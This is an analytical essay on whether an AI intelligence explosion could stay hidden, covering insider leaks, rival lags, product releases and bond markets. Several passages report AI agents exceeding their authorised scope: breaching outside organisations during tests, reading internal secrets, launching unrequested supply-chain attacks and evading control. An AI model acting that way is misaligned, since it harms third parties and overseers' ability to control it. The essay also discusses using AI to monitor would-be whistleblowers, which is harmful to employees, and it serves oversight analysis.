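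Another explanation for Anthropic's long delay is that the company didn't know about the incidents. It started its review on July 23, had found all three incidents by the next day, told the victims on July 27 and published on July 30. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed either, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Staff can't leak incidents that nobody has looked for, but this is less of a problem for an intelligence explosion, because a company would have a strong commercial interest in measuring how fast its research was going.

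More encouragingly, one disclosure led to others. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Axios reports that in the following weeks Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems during testing. If one company's intelligence explosion became public, journalists and officials would ask the other companies the same questions.

However, the first disclosure may leave out a great deal. OpenAI described the agents' message board at a security conference on August 5 but did not describe the missed warnings until three weeks later. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company limited them to the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded the warnings of May and June. If an explosion lasted four months, a disclosure spread over six weeks would take up a third of the time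 available to respond.

Information also gets out without a crisis. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* describes a mistake in Anthropic's content management system that exposed Mythos before the company planned to announce it. Bloomberg reported, according to Outlook Business, that Google engineers were frustrated by the company's delay of its Gemini 3.5 Pro model.

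Accidents like Anthropic's don't depend much on how many people know the secret. Adding them to the model at a constant rate of a per year gives

1 − e^(−(np + a)T)

If a company has one serious accident every two years, the chance of exposure in six months is 22% even if no insider talks. Adding 50 insiders, each with a 1% chance of leaking per year, raises it to 39%. The accident rate is invented, but the example shows why a small, loyal team can't bring the risk to zero.

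### How automation shrinks the circle

The automation that drives an intelligence explosion would also reduce the number of people who have to know about it, because a few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move everyone else to other projects, which would avoid a wave of departures that might reveal the secret, or dismiss them and say the layoffs were for efficiency.

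AI workers would also be easier to keep quiet than people. They can't resign or confide in a friend, and the company can record everything they write and erase their memories. It could use other AI systems to watch its human staff for signs of whistleblowing and to keep the most likely whistleblowers off the project. Dividing a project into isolated teams normally slows it down, because people lack information they need. An AI assistant with access to the whole project could avoid much of this delay by giving each employee only the facts their task required.

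A company might want to keep the explosion secret because rivals who learned of it might race harder, foreign spies might try to steal the model, and the government might shut the project down or take it over.

If the circle shrinks from 1,000 people to 50, the chance of a leak in six months falls from 99% to 22%. If the company also chooses those 50 for their loyalty, and p falls to 0.1%, the chance is only 2.5%. But the circle has to be small from the start. If it starts at 1,000 people and shrinks by the same percentage each week to reach 50 after six months, it averages 317 people, and with p at 1% the chance of a leak is still 80%.

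Even that is too favourable to the company, because people who leave the project remember what they saw. Grimes made a related mistake in his original paper. Some of his curves showed the chance of exposure falling as the conspirators died, but a secret that has come out can't become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. His main results, which assumed a constant number of conspirators, didn't change.

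An AI company's automation of its research is most likely to leak in the early stages, because hundreds of people still do the research and can see how much of it AI has taken over. Those who lose their roles also know why. If automation is gradual, the company may have to hide a process that most of its staff have already watched for a year.

AI workers may also expose a company by accident. The Hugging Face attack became public because OpenAI's agents broke into somebody else's servers. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. A company that replaced its researchers with such agents would have fewer people who might leak, but it would have to keep an enormous number of agents from doing anything outsiders could notice.

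### Why people might ignore a true warning

If an employee announced that an intelligence explosion had begun, many people would take it for advertising, because AI companies and their staff have made dramatic claims for years. The claim that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research would barely be news, since Anthropic already publishes figures on how much of its research AI does. A company could also spread false leaks in advance so that people wouldn't believe a real one.

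Hagen finds the same problem with leaks in general. He argues that a confession alone rarely settles anything, because false confessions are common. Lloyd Jowers, for example, confessed to a small part in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A jury in a civil case agreed, but the government dismissed the claim and the press paid it little attention. Hagen doesn't offer the case as proof of a plot.

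If only one leak in five convinces anybody who matters, the effective value of p falls to a fifth. With p at 1% before that reduction, a convincing leak within six months is still likely with 1,000 insiders (63%) but unlikely with 50 (5%).

An insider would be easier to believe with documents, such as logs of AI systems doing research without supervision, internal papers describing the breakthrough, or more correspondence than anyone could easily fake. Bloomberg's source on Mythos supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. But copying files at a company that monitors its computers is much riskier than talking, and an insider can spend years on safer options. In the FBI case, Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal became public. Employees who think they might have to raise the alarm would do well to decide beforehand what evidence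 they would need and who they would give it to.

People who doubt that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret also expect AI to improve gradually, in which case a leak would fit with other signs and be easier to believe. They expect only the largest companies to be capable of an explosion, so governments and journalists would have few companies to watch. They also point out that AI companies have so far worked mostly in public, because publicity brings customers, recruits and investors.

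The last answer is the best supported, but the incentives could change. A company whose AI does the research needs fewer recruits, and it can keep selling an older model while it uses the best one itself. Gradual progress inside a company can also look sudden to the public, which sees nothing between releases. If the company releases a model every six months while its research speeds up, each jump will be larger than the last. If an explosion happened entirely between two releases, outsiders who heard of it through a leak would have no other evidence to check the leak against.

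### The public may be the last to know

A secret can reach a foreign government long before it reaches the public. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an AI Futures Project essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, compares secret AGI development to the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo notes that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. The project's leaders had hidden it from Congress, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money.

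He expects something similar with AGI, which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The Chinese government would probably learn of it through spying and hacking, while the American public remained unaware. Spies have no reason to publish what they find, so leaks of this kind don't appear in Grimes's data and don't help voters or legislators respond. Rivals might also work out what was happening from their own research.

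Kokotajlo thinks the company would tell the White House, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already supported the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could also help with security and discredit anyone who talked. That might leave a few dozen people to judge whether the world's most powerful AI systems were safe.

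The comparison has limits, since it rests on a single wartime project, and a company can't count on the same patriotism or legal powers. Telling the White House would also spread the secret to more people, including many political operatives, whom Hagen considers worse at keeping secrets than intelligence professionals.

Ordinary product confidentiality might be enough to keep an intelligence explosion secret. Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. Staff keep quiet during that time because unreleased products are confidential, and few of them see anything wrong with that. A four-month explosion could begin and end within this delay, and it might be mostly over by the time employees realised that it was not a normal product secret.

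Kokotajlo used to think that openness would do harm by making rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard either way, and proposes that companies commit to openness in advance. Once their AI reached certain benchmark scores, they would publish the best results of their internal systems. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, and let employees criticise the company's safety case in public without asking permission.

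Kokotajlo accepts the drawback that some information would reach criminals and competitors sooner. But if each of 10,000 outsiders had even a 0.1% chance a year of reporting something alarming, at least one would almost certainly do so within six months. A company could still break its promise and withhold its newest model, but it would have to deceive thousands of researchers who were expecting to see it.

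## Would rivals close behind make a hidden lead impossible?

A company that keeps its own staff quiet still can't control what its competitors discover. If several companies have similar chips and models, and their researchers have read the same papers, a method that sets off an explosion at one will probably occur to the others within months. One of the others might publish it, sell a product based on it or boast about it to investors, and outsiders would then know what to ask the first company. Competition should also limit the lead, because a company can't pull far ahead if others copy or rediscover its improvements almost as fast as it makes them.

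These claims are separate because rivals might reveal that an explosion is possible while falling too far behind the leader to catch up, or they might keep up and say nothing.

### A dispute from 2008

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how large a lead one AI system could gain, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected one system to race ahead of everything else. A summary of his position, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, gives the timescale as weeks or hours.

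Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another and which keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a small group with a few brilliant ideas can't get far ahead.

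He also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leaks of information and shared technical standards narrow the gap, because others can copy the best design. Having more competitors narrows the gap between first and second place. The gap widens if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if competitors work for a long time before anyone compares their results. This last condition would apply to AI companies that stopped releasing their best models. Hanson thought the inventors of farming and industry never displaced everyone else because information leaked much more easily by then. He expected the next jump in growth to be worldwide too, unless the new barriers to sharing information resembled the one between humans and chimpanzees.

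Yudkowsky replied that AI systems couldn't share what they learned. Every project at the time had its own architecture, so an improvement to one program was of little use to another. If that was still true when an intelligence explosion began, each project's improvements, and the compounding gains from them, would stay within that project.

That premise no longer holds. The leading language models now share the transformer design, so a training method that works at one company has a good chance of working at another. Yudkowsky's other main point has held up better. He added to Hanson's list the speed at which a competitor can use its output in its own work. Having a mouse did little to help Engelbart invent the next device, but an AI system that does AI research improves its successor directly.

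Hanson's forecasts also have problems. He expected the first human-level AIs to be digital copies of human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain copying. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because most innovation consists of many small steps. He may be right about the small steps even if the date is wrong.

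The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) later argued for gradual progress without relying on copied brains. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI system before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, and the slightly worse system will already transform the world. A rival a few months behind the leader would then have something almost as good.

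Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That is growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything governments are used to. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion of the post, Yudkowsky objects that similar technologies need not have similar effects. He cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which contained very little that was new yet broke the trend in Go performance. He also knows of no forerunner of Amazon that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much as Amazon today.

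Both views could be partly right, because progress could be gradual for most of the way and then jump once AI can do the last few research tasks that need people. A rival with 95% of the leader's methods would be close behind until then and much further behind soon afterwards. Even gradual progress might not be visible, since Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff allows the acceleration to happen within one large firm.

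### How close are the rivals?

Public rankings support Hanson and Christiano so far. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, just over three months, belonged to OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

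These figures are for individual models, not companies. If a company replaces its own best model twice, and each of the three models leads for seven weeks, the company has led for nearly five months. The seven-week median therefore exaggerates how quickly companies overtake one another.

Weaker competitors aren't far behind either. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

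Followers can stay this close partly because matching a given model takes less compute over time. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every four and a half months, as Chan and colleagues assume, the compute needed falls to about a sixth within a year. A company with a third as much training compute as the leader could match the leader's model about seven months later. A company with a tenth as much would need 15 months, or about 25 months if efficiency only triples each year.

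This calculation assumes the follower knows every new method. If the leader keeps its methods secret during an explosion, the cost of reaching a given capability falls only for the leader. Followers have to pay the old price until they steal the methods or work them out.

Public lags also compare only released models. Suppose company A's public model is two months ahead of company B's. If A holds new models back for nine months and B for three, A is actually eight months ahead. If A holds them back for three months and B for nine, B is four months ahead. Kokotajlo guessed in his AI Futures Project essay that the usual delay is three to nine months, so errors of six months are quite possible, and they could be larger than the lags themselves.

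In a passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson takes reassurance from history, writing that a single project has rarely kept a powerful technology secret for long. But if an intelligence explosion lasted only four months, the project wouldn't need to keep it secret for long.

### How methods reach competitors

Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed, which can save a competitor months of experiments. This depends on people understanding the methods. Once AI systems make most of the discoveries, fewer people will understand the methods behind them, and the AI systems can't leave for a competitor as researchers do.

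Publication spreads methods further. The transformer reached every competitor at once because Google's researchers described it in a paper. But companies choose whether to publish, and one that believed it had started an intelligence explosion would have an obvious reason to stop. Its earlier papers would still help rivals reach the same starting point.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, though this doesn't reveal how the developer produced those abilities. The method works only on a model the competitor can use, so a company that sells an old model and keeps its best one for its own research exposes only the old one.

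Theft can transfer far more in a single day. Aschenbrenner (2024) claimed that America's leading AI labs treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. That was an accusation, and security may have improved since. A thief who copied a finished model would have everything the leader had achieved by then, though running millions of AI researchers on it would still take an enormous number of chips. Theft could therefore keep a foreign rival close without the public learning anything.

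Independent discovery is the hardest channel to block, because it needs no contact between the companies. It is also likely to work at the beginning of an explosion, because a rival mainly needs AI that can do the research, and the leading companies are all working towards that already.

Rediscovery by rivals does much less to limit the lead once the leader has automated its research. If the leader's research runs ten times faster than a rival's, the rival needs about ten months to rediscover what the leader finds in one. Until the rival automates its own research, rediscovery can't keep the gap from growing.

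### Four months behind, or forty

Suppose a rival is four months behind the leader, and both are progressing at the normal pace. The leader then automates its research and speeds up tenfold. Four months later, the rival reaches the same point and speeds up by the same amount. If the leader's pace is m times normal and the rival's lag is d months, then t months after the leader speeds up the gap is

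d + (m − 1) × t

months of normal progress. It grows until the rival speeds up too, at which point it is m × d, and then it stays there.

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap if the rival follows after four months | Gap if the rival never follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 40 | 58 |
| 12 | 40 | 112 |

In the middle column, the rival always reaches the leader's position four months later, so a chart of calendar lags would show nothing unusual. But the leader's systems are now 40 months of normal progress ahead. If four months is enough time to do something irreversible with them, a close rival offers little protection. In the last column, the leader is more than nine years of normal progress ahead after a year, and the gap keeps growing as long as the pace lasts.

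The tenfold jump in this example is sudden. In the 29-month example from the section on timing, the pace rises smoothly, and a rival four months behind stays much closer. When the leader's pace has doubled, after 16 months, the gap equals about seven months of normal progress. It reaches 26 months when the leader's pace has risen tenfold. Close rivals therefore limit the lead much more in a slow explosion than in a sudden one, which is more dangerous.

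Copying reduces the gap only if it is fast enough. If a rival copies every improvement after a fixed delay, the gap is that delay multiplied by the leader's pace. At ten times the normal pace, rivals would have to copy each improvement within 12 days to keep the gap at four months of progress at the normal pace. A spy with continuing access to the leader's computers might copy improvements that quickly, but a researcher who resigns and joins a rival would probably take longer.

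The example also assumes that both companies speed up equally. Forethought expects the company with the most chips and the best algorithms to have the faster explosion, and warns that power could concentrate in one company if the leader gets very far ahead. If the rival follows after four months but runs at only five times the normal pace, the gap reaches 80 months after a year.

If the explosion faded, a rival could close most of the gap. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down. If the leader returned to the normal pace at that point while the rival was still improving ten times faster, a lead equal to 40 months of normal progress would shrink to four months' worth after four months. A compute bottleneck could therefore return the two to roughly their earlier positions, although the leader would have had its advantage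 in the meantime.

Outsiders who want to detect an acceleration should watch the gap in ability as well as the lag in months. Epoch finds that open-weight models trail the frontier by four months and by an average of 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take more than six months. The frontier may have sped up this year, but releases also come in jumps, so the two averages needn't agree. It would be more worrying if the point gap kept widening while the lag in months stayed the same.

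### Reasons to hurry and to hide

Competitors would be unusually well placed to notice an intelligence explosion. Their engineers know what normal progress looks like, hear from job applicants, and can judge whether a rumour is technically plausible. A company that feared falling permanently behind would also have a strong reason to alert the government. But officials might dismiss the warning as a complaint from a losing competitor. And a company that expected its own explosion to begin within weeks might keep quiet, because officials would investigate it next.

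Close competition also gives the leader more reason for secrecy. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that competitors share less when they see themselves as racing for one great prize than when each earns a little more for a little more progress. An explosion would push AI companies towards seeing their competition as a race for one prize. A four-month lead that used to equal four months of progress would equal 40 months at the old pace, and the leader could lose most of that lead if a method leaked.

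A company can hide its methods without hiding that its research has accelerated. It has a strong reason to hide the methods, since rivals could use them at once, but less reason to hide the acceleration, particularly if Kokotajlo is right that rivals will race about as hard whatever they hear. Anthropic already publishes how much of its research is done by AI without explaining how others could do the same. If that practice continues, the pace of research could stay public even if competition makes the technology more secret.

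Competition might not keep an acceleration visible if the company feared its own government or a foreign one more than its competitors. Zvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that countries facing a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, including war. A company that expected such a reaction would want to conceal the acceleration itself. He also thinks strong competition could force a company or country to choose between deploying superintelligence and losing.

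A short lead puts pressure on a company to hurry, because it can pause to test its systems only until its rival catches up. If the rival doesn't steal anything, a four-month lead allows a pause of up to four months, and a seven-week lead allows only seven weeks. During a tenfold acceleration, pausing for one month means giving up ten months of progress at the earlier pace. Executives who would accept a month's delay today might refuse it then, although the systems would need more testing.

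Several companies could also enter the explosion within a few months of one another. The explosion would then be harder to hide, because each company would have its own staff, accidents and customers, but it would not necessarily be slow. In 2008, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that many AI systems would share their improvements and advance together, with no single project in the lead. He thought people would still be left behind, like a country that can't adopt any of the technologies its neighbours are inventing.

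## Would the gains show up in products, revenue and financial markets?

A company whose AI had begun to improve itself would have better models than anyone else and an obvious reason to sell them. AI companies need revenue, continued investment, and recruits who could easily work elsewhere, and a strong product attracts all three. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it, so a sudden jump in ability would be public within days. The company may also get help with training, because customers bring problems that its own staff wouldn't think of.

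A company that held back its best model would lose sales, and investors would ask why it was spending more every quarter while its products stayed the same. On this argument, the company reveals its progress by trying to make money, so outsiders can learn of it without a leak. That is probably why they know as much as they do about today's models. But the argument holds only while selling the best model is worth more to the company than keeping it to itself.

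### The price of holding a model back

A company can keep selling its old model while it uses the new one for research. Suppose the new model would bring in $6 billion a month and the old one still brings in $5 billion. Withholding the new one for six months would then cost $6 billion, about an eighth of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. Most companies wouldn't give up that much money, but one that expected six months of faster research to put it years ahead might accept the loss.

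Competition makes the delay more expensive. If rivals' new products cut the old model's income by 10% a month, the same delay costs about $12.6 billion, and each further month costs more than the last.

Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to shift towards using their models internally rather than selling them. If the first company to build AI that is generally smarter than people takes nearly the whole market, selling today's models would earn little by comparison. Their clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. The company would presumably keep everything it develops before then internal.

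Some AI companies have already waited a long time to release finished models. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, more than a year before making it public.

A company could also sell a smaller, weaker version of its best model, so that customers saw only steady improvement. It could offer the full model to a few buyers, such as trading firms, that would pay a great deal and keep quiet. Or it could show the model to large investors under a confidentiality agreement. That would satisfy the investors without informing the public, though each investor who saw the model could reveal what they had seen.

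### What 2026 showed outsiders

Publicly available figures from the past year offer plenty of support for the commercial argument. Unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026), up from more than $20 billion in 2025. The best public score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

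OpenAI also held back some of its most capable systems, and outsiders learned about them in other ways. On September 1, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its own risk framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The version OpenAI began rolling out two days later refuses advanced hacking requests, so ordinary customers couldn't measure those abilities.

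The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with access that customers lacked, gave outsiders an independent measurement of the model's behavior almost four weeks after the launch. On September 28, it reported on simulated tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29% of runs, the model carried out a software supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment without anyone asking it to, compared with 6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

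The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the scope that staff had authorised. The public learned from the report that a newer model existed and that OpenAI had trouble controlling it. But customers couldn't test the unreleased model, so they had no way of finding out how far it had advanced beyond the earlier Astra model.

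On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians also can't verify how much computing the results took or how many attempts failed.

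In these cases, OpenAI does not appear to have been hiding an intelligence explosion. It announced Astra's restrictions itself and advertised the work of its unreleased mathematics model. But sales to customers played almost no part in revealing these systems. Outsiders relied on OpenAI's announcements, a government tester and a newspaper. A company that wanted to keep its best model for research could also say, perhaps correctly, that the model was too dangerous to release.

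### Faster algorithms, ordinary growth

Even if a company sold every model on the day it was ready, its progress might not show up in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Algorithmic progress sustains its own acceleration if

e + n × h > 1

A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises narrow capability by h%, and a 1% rise in narrow capability makes improvements to algorithms arrive n% faster. The remaining term, e, is the direct effect of past discoveries, measured by how much faster improvements arrive when efficiency rises by 1% and capability stays the same.

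Broad capability doesn't appear in this condition, because AI that is good at improving algorithms can keep doing so whether or not it is any use to a hospital or a law firm. For broad capability to accelerate as well, a stricter condition has to hold:

e + n × h + x > 1

Here x measures how the benefit to ordinary work from better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. If a 1% gain in efficiency always raises broad capability by the same percentage, x is zero and the two conditions are identical. If the benefit shrinks by half a per cent each time efficiency rises by 1%, x is −0.5.

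As an invented example, suppose e is 0.5, n × h is 0.8 and x is −0.5. The first sum is 1.3, so algorithmic progress speeds up. The second is 0.8, so growth in broad capability slows down. The table shows each growth rate relative to its starting value.

| Algorithmic efficiency | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of broad progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
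| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.25 |

In the last row, algorithms are improving eight times as fast as at the start, while the abilities that matter to most businesses are improving at a quarter of their original pace. An economist who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that AI progress was slowing.

Cunningham and colleagues think x could be negative because the two kinds of capability need different data. A computer can check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, so AI can learn from an enormous number of attempts. Business strategies are harder to learn because a computer can't check them that way, and good examples to learn from may run short. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

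They also call the clean division a strong simplification. Work that computers can check includes much of mathematics and programming, so a narrow acceleration would have real but very uneven effects outside the company. It might produce a great many proofs and programs while most offices carried on as before. OpenAI's manuscripts are consistent with such an acceleration, but also with a company simply using a lot of computing on mathematics.

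Narrow progress could still make money, since AI companies already sell coding tools. It could also be dangerous, because hacking may improve along with algorithms now that both have results that are easy to check. Progress might not stay narrow, either. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly make progress broad. In that case, there would have been no warning in growth figures until the dangerous part was under way.

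National statistics are a poor place to look for the gains. OpenAI's reported revenue equals roughly 0.2% of American GDP, so growth figures would barely change even if that revenue doubled overnight.

### Telling an explosion from a good year

A benchmark index should pick up narrow gains better than GDP does, because many benchmarks test coding and mathematics. But outsiders can score only the models they can use. If a company releases every model six months after finishing it, the public trend will show any acceleration six months late, after a four-month explosion would have ended.

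A company could also hide the bend entirely by releasing its improvements slowly. Suppose its research runs at ten times the normal pace for four months while its releases stay on the old trend. It makes 40 months of progress and releases four months' worth, which leaves enough to continue the public trend for another three years. At the usual 15 points a year on Epoch's index, its best internal model would be 45 points ahead of its best public one, compared with the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

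Something much milder may already have happened at Anthropic, where METR found scores rising at nearly twice their earlier rate. But between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best public score from any company rose at about 16 points a year, hardly more than usual. The comparison isn't exact, because the first figure covers only Anthropic and the second covers whichever company was leading at the time.

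Companies could make the public trend more informative by stating, with every release, when they first had the model working and how it scored at the time. Outsiders could then plot progress by when it happened. They would still learn of it late, but they could tell whether the delay was growing, and a company whose delay went from three months to nine would need to explain why.

Revenue would be a noisy sign of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year, or grows 32% a quarter. If an explosion raised that to ninefold a year, quarterly growth would jump to 73%, but revenue figures could also jump that much for other reasons. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September. Taken at face value, that is growth of up to about 75% in under seven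 weeks, and the explanation could be a popular product, new contracts or sources who counted different things.

Revenue also misses much of AI's value. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that users gain substantially more than the companies earn. When rivals are close behind, a company may have to pass most of the benefit of an improvement on to customers through lower prices or higher usage limits, so its models could get much better while its revenue barely changed.

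Adoption is slower still. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Those past three years included some of AI's fastest progress ever. If the effects on firms were that hard to find, a burst of progress that lasts a few months is unlikely to show up in adoption figures, particularly if firms can't buy the resulting models.

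The most useful commercial evidence would probably be a company's research spending continuing to rise while its releases, prices and sales stayed on trend. The company would be either wasting money or building something it wasn't selling. Many companies waste money, so you couldn't tell which from this pattern alone.

### What interest rates could reveal

Investors trade on what they expect, so financial prices might move before the gains appear in products or statistics. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the price to watch is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

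In the simplest version of the theory,

r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the chance each year that everyone dies, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as growth above 30% a year. If everyone were sure of growth at exactly that rate, the real interest rate would be 31%. If they expected ordinary growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 13%.

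Share prices are harder to interpret than bond prices. Rapid growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing. Bonds avoid some of this ambiguity because their payments are fixed.

Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates, using data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89 countries. In the blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

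Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates depends on what growth consists of. People would soon have enough and stop saving if growth mainly brought more of the same goods, but they might save more to afford new things worth buying, such as a cure for ageing. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) instead predicts a larger rise in rates than the simple formula gives. It models an economy in which a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the main scenarios, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16% before the technology arrives.

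So far, the evidence from bond markets doesn't fit the theory well. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) looked at US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. This happened mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

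In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average AI release lowered either investors' expected consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It would be odd if faster AI progress made investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The gains might go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, or to shareholders at the expense of people who buy safe bonds. Or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

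Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated an earlier version of the exercise with 47 models, including 23 that anyone could download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a point around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. A bigger problem for using bonds as an alarm is that the reaction didn't depend noticeably on how well a model performed, how close it was to the frontier or whether forecasters moved their date for general AI. It depended mostly on whether people could download the model. With so few releases, the pattern might also come from unrelated news at the time.

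The real interest rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, once temporary shocks have passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. To see whether AI news was responsible, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the rate's movements during the three-day windows around AI releases. The rate fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points over those windows. They found that news about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it, and they call the rise a puzzle.

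Perhaps investors learn about AI gradually, from spending plans and rumours, rather than on release days. A Reuters columnist suggests that long-term bond markets may finally be adjusting to the latest increases in AI spending, although inflation caused by oil prices has also pushed yields up. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the spending. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so they presumably expect a boom. But a boom in data centres would raise demand for capital, and therefore interest rates, whether or not any company's AI was improving itself.

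Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Fed governor, who expects AI to raise the long-run real rate. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates for some time. If an intelligence explosion could push rates either way, a move in either direction is weak evidence that one is happening.

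The more basic objection is that prices reflect only what investors know and believe. If 50 people inside a company knew that an explosion had begun, they couldn't noticeably move US Treasury prices even if they bet everything they owned. Some might not want to bet on human extinction, since they wouldn't live to collect any winnings. Andrews and Farboodi did find that yields started moving before models came out, and some outside experts had access to some of the models by then. That could mean private information reaches bond prices, or only that investors had guessed the release dates.

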